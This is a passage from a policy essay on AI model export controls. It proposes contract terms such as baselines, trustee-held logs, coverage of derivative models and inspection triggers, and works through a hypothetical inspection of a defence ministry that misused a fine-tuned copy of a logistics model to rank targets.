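According to Lawfare, the Trump administration was reportedly considering going further by issuing an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models and by adding the Chinese developer Moonshot AI to the Entity List. The Treasury Secretary said sanctions were also possible. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Such measures can put pressure on a developer and on American hosts, but they can't affect a copy on a foreign customer's server.

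Restricting chips is a better way to control large models than small ones. With each weight compressed to half a byte, a model with 13 billion weights, like the one behind ChatBIT, takes up 6.5 gigabytes and can run on a good gaming computer. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, which at the same compression would take up about 336 gigabytes and require at least five chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Denying a country thousands of chips can limit how many people use such a model at once, but a single smuggled server can still run it.

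Just Security argues that export controls can still protect especially sensitive military technology and delay a rival, but are unlikely to decide who leads in AI when open models spread improvements around the world. Even a delay could help a late investigation if it gives the supplier time to find out what happened, but only while the customer still needs something the supplier can withhold.

Governments have the most control before a developer publishes the weights. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that safety reviews mean little unless the government can ban models that fail them, including open-weight ones. It quotes the reporter Tony Peng's version of the usual objection, that a US ban would stop only law-abiding Americans while "bad actors abroad would simply download them". The article compares this to the argument that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding. The comparison is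 fair for a model that an American developer has not yet released, since a ban could keep the weights from getting out. It works less well for a model already on thousands of computers or one published by a Chinese company, where Peng is largely right.

American law may also limit such a ban, because publishing weights might count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers that question unsettled but thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway.

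China has begun to consider export controls of its own. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, describes a surprise proposal that worried foreign start-ups and research institutions relying on China's open models. Thorbecke reads it as a signal that Beijing could stop exporting the models, not as a decision to do so. If it did, foreign users could not get later versions but could keep running the ones they had already downloaded.

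## Writing export terms that make a later inspection possible

A supplier that installs a model for one customer can require a signed contract before handing over the file, whereas a developer that publishes its weights can do little more than attach a licence. The supplier can obtain inspection rights most easily when negotiating that contract, because the customer wants the model and nobody has accused the customer of anything yet.

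The earlier cases suggest nine terms. Each has a cost, which is partly why suppliers leave them out.

| Term | Failure it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A list of permitted and forbidden uses | India could argue that "peaceful" use included an explosion | The list goes out of date as people find new uses |
| A baseline record of the model and hardware | Nobody could pick out Norway's heavy water once Israel had mixed it | The customer has to report every change of equipment |
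| Logs in the hands of an independent party | Norway never saw Dimona's refill log | The log holder becomes a target for spies |
| Coverage of fine-tuned and distilled models | Canada's proposed audit of CIRUS left out plutonium from Indian fuel | The customer's own work falls under foreign terms |
| A defined trigger for inspection | Canada had no procedure for following up its worries about CIRUS in 1968 | A rival can plant a false report |
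| Deadlines for access | Norway and Israel argued for three years | The customer has less time to protect unrelated secrets |
| Protection of secrets | American intelligence used the UN's work in Iraq to eavesdrop | Inspectors see less |
| Automatic consequences for refusal | Israel refused measurements at Dimona in 1964 and paid no price | An honest customer may lose service over a misunderstanding |
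| Survival after the contract ends | Some nuclear safeguards stop when the agreement expires | The customer stays bound after the supplier has stopped helping it |

### Drafting the terms

The most detailed official template for such terms is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), an American regulation on chips and model weights. The Biden administration issued it in its last days, and the Trump administration never enforced it. Its list of forbidden uses shows how a pledge can be too vague to test. Approved data centres could not support "repression of democracy", including through "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance". An inspector can establish that a data centre stored millions of phone calls, but would have trouble proving that the surveillance was arbitrary. A clause against using an exported model to transcribe or search intercepted calls would be much easier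 to check.

The contract also has to cover uses that are on neither list. If it permits them, the customer can do anything the supplier failed to anticipate, but if it forbids them until the supplier agrees in writing, the supplier will spend a lot of time approving routine uses such as spreadsheets.

For the baseline, the two sides would record the hash of the weights file, the serial number of every chip and the model's answers to a private set of questions. The supplier would put a different fingerprint in each customer's copy and register each fingerprint's secret with a third party. Similarly, the Diffusion Rule would have required approved operators to report twice a year how many chips they had at each site and how many they had lost, moved or resold.

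Storing logs for years costs little, but guarding them is expensive. A ministry that runs 1,500 text jobs a day, at 20 kilobytes each, would fill about 55 gigabytes in the five years for which the rule required records. If every job included a 5-megabyte picture, the total would be about 14 terabytes, which fits on a disk or two. Five years may be too short, since Vanunu spoke out almost 23 years after Dimona's reactor started.

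The rule's control on model weights also covered fine-tuned and quantized models, but it did not name distillation, so a customer could have argued that it excluded a new model trained on the original's output. A contract should name distillation and set a threshold for how much training on that output counts. Without a threshold, the contract would cover even a model trained on one paragraph of the output, though some customers will be tempted to stay just below any threshold it sets.

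The contract should not require proof of misuse before an inspection, because the inspection is meant to look for that proof. It could instead require a report that names a system, a place and a period, and comes from a person or document that somebody can examine. A panel could decide whether a report qualifies, with each side choosing one member and those two choosing a third. The contract should also allow one or two visits a year without any such report, so that a request to enter doesn't amount to an accusation.

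Under the Diffusion Rule, failure to comply "may result in revocation" of an operator's approved status. That left the decision to officials, who might have had diplomatic reasons not to revoke it. A contract can set the consequences in advance, for example by stopping software updates 10 days after a refused inspection and chip deliveries after 30. A harsher contract can also require that the model need a key that the supplier renews every 90 days. If the supplier withholds the key, the copy stops working unless someone has bypassed the key check.

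The use pledge should last as long as anybody runs the model or a model derived from it, and the right to inspect should last as long as the logs exist. The supplier may go bankrupt or change owners, so the contract should specify who inherits the right.

### A logistics model accused of choosing targets

In a hypothetical case, a company installs a model at a foreign defence ministry on 1 March 2027. The ministry may use it to plan transport, stocks and repairs. It must not use the model, or any model derived from it, to identify, rank or recommend targets for attack, even if an officer makes the final decision.

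The model runs on 64 chips in one building. The servers log every job, along with the hash of the model that ran it, and send an encrypted copy of the log each night to a trustee in a third country. Opening the log takes two keys, one held by the trustee and the other by the contract's three-member panel.

On 4 October 2028 a newspaper quotes a former contractor who says that a program called Depot Planner ranks buildings for air strikes. The case then runs as follows:

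1. **5 October.** The supplier notifies the trustee, the panel and the ministry. The trustee seals its copy of the log, and the ministry must stop deleting files.
2. **10 October.** The panel decides that the report meets the test, because it names a system, a place and a period, and the contractor will answer questions. The ministry has ten days to admit inspectors.
3. **19 October.** Three inspectors from a neutral country enter with ministry escorts. They find all 64 chips, and the delivered file matches its hash. Beside it is a second file that the ministry never declared. Its weights score 0.99 for similarity to the original, so it is almost certainly a fine-tuned copy.
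4. **23 October to 6 November.** The inspectors read log entries in a closed room at the ministry. They may take away counts and categories, but no names, places or pictures.
5. **9 November.** The ministry gets a draft finding and has 14 days to reply.
6. **30 November.** The inspectors send their final finding to both sides, 57 days after the article.

The log for 2028 lists 400,000 jobs. The delivered model ran 380,000 of them and the undeclared copy ran 20,000. Reading them all would expose far more military information than the inspectors need, so they draw 300 at random from each group. All 300 from the delivered model concern transport, stocks or repairs. At the usual 95% confidence level, this means that at most about 1% of that model's jobs, or 3,800, concerned anything else.

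Of the 300 jobs sampled from the undeclared copy, 219 (73%) ranked buildings or vehicles for attack. The margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way, so the ministry ran between about 13,600 and 15,600 such jobs.

The inspectors also look for jobs missing from the log. In September 2028 the 64 chips had 46,080 chip-hours available. Logged jobs used 44,000 and maintenance 1,500. The remaining 580 chip-hours are enough to run one eight-chip server for about three days, so the ministry can't have hidden much work in that building that month.

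The ministry replied that officers chose every target and the program only sorted a list. This defense fails because the contract forbids ranking. If the contract had only limited the program's use to "logistics", the ministry could have argued that deciding where to send bombs is logistics.

The inspectors find that the ministry broke its pledge at this site. Without the air force's records, they can't tell whether a strike ever followed one of the rankings. They also can't tell whether another copy is running elsewhere. The supplier stops its updates and demands that the ministry delete every copy, though nobody can prove that it has done so.

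Without the logs, the inspectors would still have found the second file, and tests would have shown that it was good at ranking targets. But the ministry could have called it a junior officer's experiment that nobody used. The inspectors could have established that the ministry had failed to declare a fine-tuned copy, but they could not have concluded anything about its use. Logs kept only at the ministry would have helped little more, because the ministry had 15 days between the article and the visit to rewrite or delete them.

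Leaving out derivative coverage would have done more damage. The contract would have applied only to the file whose hash the two sides recorded at delivery. The log would have contained only that file's 380,000 jobs, and the inspectors would have had no right to open the second file. They might have noticed the missing chip-hours, but the ministry could have attributed those to its own software. The inspectors would have reported, correctly, that they had found no misuse of the delivered model, and the ministry could have published that report while still choosing targets with the copy.

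If the ministry had refused entry, the panel could still have found the 20,000 jobs in the trustee's log, but it could not have examined the second file or counted the chips.

### Who should inspect

| Inspector | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier | Knows the model and can withhold updates | Earns money from the customer |
| The exporting government | Can withhold chips and impose penalties | The customer may suspect spying |
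| An agreed third party | Both sides can accept it | Has no power of its own |
| An international agency | Could apply one set of rules to every country | Does not exist yet |

Microsoft's partnership with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, is an example of a supplier obtaining audit rights early. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and the two companies signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which despite its name binds the companies and not their governments. According to Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024), the companies developed the agreement in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments, which also oversee how the companies carry it out.

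Microsoft says its agreement with G42 commits both companies to meet or exceed American standards for security, export controls, technology transfer, data protection, responsible AI and customer checks. CRN's *Microsoft To Invest $1.5B In UAE AI Developer G42* cites a New York Times report that Microsoft may audit G42's use of its technology and that G42 must ask permission before sharing it.

This gives Microsoft a right that Canada never had at CIRUS. But Microsoft part-owns G42, the company it would audit, and plans to spend $15.2 billion in the Emirates between 2023 and 2029, so an adverse finding would hurt its own business. Its public account of the agreement also omits what would trigger an audit, how soon G42 would have to give auditors access, and what would happen if G42 refused.

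A supplier that wants to read a customer's data must also arrange that in advance. Microsoft did not open the Israeli defence ministry's files. It had "a standard commercial relationship" with the ministry, according to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up*.

The exporting government has more power than a supplier, but also more reasons to want the information for itself. A third party suits the ministry case better. The Diffusion Rule provided for outside assessors, who would have certified each data centre's security every year. Checking locks and guards is easier than judging what a ministry asked a model to do, so the contract would have to name suitable inspectors and provide money to train them. Both sides should put the money into a fund before delivery, so that the inspectors don't depend on the supplier for their next job.

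Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that doesn't exist yet. If they are right, a moderately skilled inspector whom the ministry will admit is more useful than an expert it would turn away. The supplier's engineers could advise from outside the room, and the exporting government could apply the penalties.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would both check safeguards and spread the benefits of AI. It would grow out of the existing network of national AI safety institutes. Countries without a system of AI regulation certified by the agency could not import advanced chips. A chip registry and random audits would support the ban. Belfield thinks chips are a good point of control because one to three companies dominate many steps in making them,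 whereas 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the main dual-use nuclear goods.

The proposal targets the largest training runs, which Belfield expects only five to ten companies to carry out, so it would probably miss a ministry that fine-tunes a finished model on 64 chips. Belfield also expects these institutions to take years or decades to build. A supplier signing a contract now could still include a clause that hands the inspections to such an agency if governments create one, much as Norway's 1959 agreement allowed for the IAEA to take over.

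### What American export programmes require

The Diffusion Rule would have let American officials see records and carry out on-site reviews at approved foreign data centres. The November 2026 rule on remote access abolished that approval scheme, as Holland & Knight explains. The control on model weights is gone too, so a company that installs a model at a foreign ministry mostly has to write its own monitoring terms.

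American chip rules reach further after delivery. National Law Review notes that a data centre may need a new authorisation for chips it already has if it starts renting more than the permitted amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The exporter must warn the buyer of this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the duty applies even to a later owner who took no part in the original sale. Data centres already providing such access have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

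The rule has a trigger, a deadline and a consequence, but it covers who rents the computing power, not what they do with it. WilmerHale adds that the bureau appears to be claiming more legal authority than before. A supplier would be wise to put the same duties in its contract, because there they rest on the buyer's consent.

Conditions in the Federal Register from January 2026 require buyers of certain advanced chips in China to screen their customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. Cloud companies there must also promise not to transfer the weights of models trained on the chips, according to National Law Review. This promise resembles the nuclear rule that safeguards follow the plutonium a reactor makes.

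The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) loosened export rules by letting Emirati government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces, receive advanced AI chips without a licence. G42 and its affiliate Core42 can do so until 6 April 2027. Bans on particular end uses still apply, and the United States keeps an export control officer in the country. But officials usually attach monitoring conditions to a licence, so waiving it removes an opportunity to impose them. The expiry date for G42 partly makes up for this, because the company will have to satisfy American officials again if it hasn't become a US company by then.

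The American AI Exports Program promotes packages of chips, models and applications to foreign buyers. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) lists defence among the possible uses. Applicants must describe their export-control compliance programme and any sensitive end uses, but they aren't required to include a plan for checking use after delivery.

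Commerce has selected 33 groups of companies, led by 19 firms, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. Commerce was due to open a second route on 30 November 2026 for groups formed around a particular foreign deal. That route would be a natural place to require inspection terms, since the buyer and the intended use are already known.

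### What recipients object to

A defence ministry's logistics records show where its units are, what they lack and how soon they could move. Under the terms in the example, foreigners could read such records about two weeks after a newspaper made an accusation. Scholars at Fudan University warn that American checks would turn data centres in other countries into something like a US "enclave".

The customer's advance consent answers part of this objection. The contract can also let a local judge hear urgent complaints within the ten days and limit what inspectors take away. But a real inspection requires the customer to give up some control, because if the judge could cancel it, the accused government might in effect be deciding whether it gets inspected.

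The complaint about unequal treatment is harder to answer. The Diffusion Rule favoured 18 foreign destinations and set limits for most others. When the US government moved the Emirates into a favoured group in 2026, it cited their export controls, but also their investments and their help in a recent American military operation. The Fudan scholars quote Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, who worried that the government intended a draft chip rule as "negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security".

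The United States has also resisted such terms. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused, and in February 2026 it designated the company a supply-chain risk. A supplier can remove some of the favouritism by offering every foreign customer the same contract, but it probably can't get its own country's armed forces to sign it.

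The trustee's archive would be an obvious target for espionage, and some ministries will never send their logs abroad, even encrypted. A weaker arrangement leaves the log in a sealed room at the ministry and sends the trustee only its hashes. The ministry could then destroy the log but could not secretly rewrite it, and the contract could treat missing entries as a refusal. Inspectors would know that the ministry had destroyed evidence, but not what the evidence contained.

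The export terms could also let a program that both sides have approved read the log inside protected hardware and report only totals. Scher and Thiergart discuss using such hardware to test models and warn that today's chips may not be secure enough against a determined government.

At the G7 summit in June 2026, President Macron of France objected to dependence on a country that "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". The Fable 5 shutdown that month showed that the risk was real. A contract can require the supplier to wait for the panel's finding before disabling anything, and can limit the supplier to withholding updates and new chips, so that an installed model keeps running. But the supplier can't promise that its own government will wait, and a supplier that gives up the ability to shut down the technology loses much of its leverage. A treaty between the two governments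 could limit when either may order a shutdown, though a government that thinks its security is at stake may ignore the treaty.

Buyers can also avoid all of these terms by downloading a Chinese open-weight model. In July 2026, American government evaluators judged one of these, GLM-5.2, roughly equal to an American model about six months older. That is probably good enough for most ministries. Some governments' projects, such as the Emirati model K2 Think and Singapore's SEA-LION, already use versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen.

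Strict terms may drive the customers who most need inspecting to models they can download for free. A supplier can offer things a free download doesn't include, such as chips, technical support and help with security. An honest ministry may also value being able to disprove a false accusation, but one that already intends to use a model for choosing targets will probably still take the download.
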